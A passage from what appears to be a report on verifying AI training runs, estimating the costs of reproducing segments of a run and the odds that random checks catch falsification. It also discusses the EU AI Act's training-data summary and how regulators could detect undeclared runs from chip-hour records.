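A verifier with the same type of chip and the same software can reproduce results exactly, with less overhead. Xia and colleagues repeated 2,100 steps on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every bit matched. The developer still has to use settings that make the chip add numbers in the same order each time. These settings and the record-keeping together made training a 7-billion-parameter model 13% slower with short texts and 50% slower with texts four times as long.

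This remedy is the most practical for exact checks, but it requires a trusted cluster for each accelerator family. Each cluster needs enough memory to hold the model and its training state. At 12 bytes per parameter, the 400-billion-parameter model from earlier needs 4.8 terabytes, or at least 60 H100s. At $25,000 each, those chips would cost $1.5 million. Five such clusters, one for each large maker, would cost about $7.5 million if each cost the same.

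Getting access to the chips is a bigger obstacle than paying for them. A regulator can buy Nvidia and AMD chips, but Google and Amazon keep most of their chips in their own data centres, so the regulator might have to use a sealed-off part of the developer's site instead. If a developer splits a model across chips from different makers, as Hu and colleagues did with AMD and Nvidia, the regulator needs both kinds, connected in a similar way.

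Choi and colleagues suggested that the developer could repeat a segment on its own chips and save checkpoints at shorter intervals. The verifier would then have less to repeat, but it would still need suitable hardware for the part it did repeat.

### What repeating 1% of a run costs

A run of 10^25 operations takes about 3.5 million hours of H100 time at 40% of the chip's rated 8-bit speed. At $3 an hour, that costs $10.5 million, so:

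cost of repeating 1% = 35,000 hours × $3 ≈ $105,000

The table applies the measured slowdowns to this run. They come from much smaller models, so the amounts are only a rough guide.

| Remedy | Effect on the original run | Extra cost to the developer | Cost of repeating 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error tolerance | None | None | $105,000 |
| Same chips with repeatable settings | 13–50% longer | $1.4–5.3 million | $119,000–$158,000 |
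| Rounding log | 20–40% longer | $2.1–4.2 million | $137,000–$179,000 |
| Fixed order on all hardware | 5.2–6.8 times as long | $44–61 million | $550,000–$710,000 |

Repeating 1% of the run takes little compute, but exact matching requires the developer to slow down the whole run because it doesn't know which 1% the verifier will choose. For a large developer, an error tolerance or a verifier with the same chips is therefore much more realistic than a fixed order of operations on all hardware.

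The chance that a 1% check catches cheating depends on the number of segments, by the same formula as for FlexHEG's random checks. If the verifier divides the run into 1,000 segments and repeats ten, it has a 65% chance of catching a developer who falsified 10% of them. With 10,000 segments and 100 repeated, the chance rises to more than 99.99% for the same amount of computing. If the developer falsified only 1% of those 10,000 segments, the chance would be 63%.

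Shorter segments require more checkpoints. For the 400-billion-parameter model, 10,000 checkpoints would take up 48,000 terabytes, which would cost about $2.4 million at an assumed $50 per terabyte. Nguyen and colleagues reduced storage by having the verifier choose segments while training continued, so that the developer could delete the checkpoints the verifier hadn't chosen.

A regulator couldn't repeat part of every run. Repeating 1% of the work done by the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 would have kept about 200,000 H100-equivalents permanently busy. The regulator would have to concentrate on the largest runs or on developers it had reason to suspect.

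### The EU's summary of training data

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires a developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. Complying doesn't require repeating any of the training. The requirement also applies to models below the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

The European Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025. Developers have to describe the main public datasets, licensed data, data from users and data generated by other models. They also have to list the internet domains they collected the most content from, generally the top 10%. The summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights.

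The summary would be the same whether the developer trained on TPUs, Ascends or a mixture, so it passes both the maker test and the program test. But the developer writes it, and a list of domains doesn't contain enough detail for a verifier to repeat a segment or run the memorisation test. Someone could show that a model had memorised a book missing from the summary, but it is much harder to show that a model never trained on something.

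Developers could make the summary easier to check by hashing the full dataset before training and giving the hash to a regulator, though the AI Act doesn't require this. If a dispute arose later, the regulator could ask for the data, confirm that it matched the hash, and compare it with the summary and the checkpoints.

### Runs that nobody declares

Even a perfect transcript of one run provides no evidence about another run that the developer kept secret. The EU summary has the same weakness, and a company that uses a model only internally may not have to publish a summary.

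Shavit's random hashes would expose secret runs on registered chips, because the developer would have to explain every hash that inspectors found. They wouldn't expose runs on smuggled chips, at hidden sites or on older chips without the necessary firmware. Shavit also expected regulators to exempt some chips at first, because firmware can't easily distinguish AI training from work such as climate modelling.

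Without such firmware, a verifier can compare the chip-hours available in a declared cluster with those in the developer's verified records. Suppose 10,000 H100s provide 21.6 million chip-hours over 90 days, and the records account for 17.6 million. The other 4 million would be enough for a secret run of 10^25 operations. The developer would have to show that the chips were idle, under repair or serving users during those hours, perhaps using network records.

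A developer could also hide work by exaggerating how long its declared runs took. If it claimed to have reached 30% of the chips' rated speed but actually reached 40%, it would have a quarter of the claimed chip-hours left for undeclared work. Baker and colleagues therefore want verifiers to estimate the best speed that a cluster could achieve on each declared job. In a mixed cluster, verifiers would need a separate estimate for each accelerator family, because the same program can reach very different shares of the rated speed on different makers' chips.
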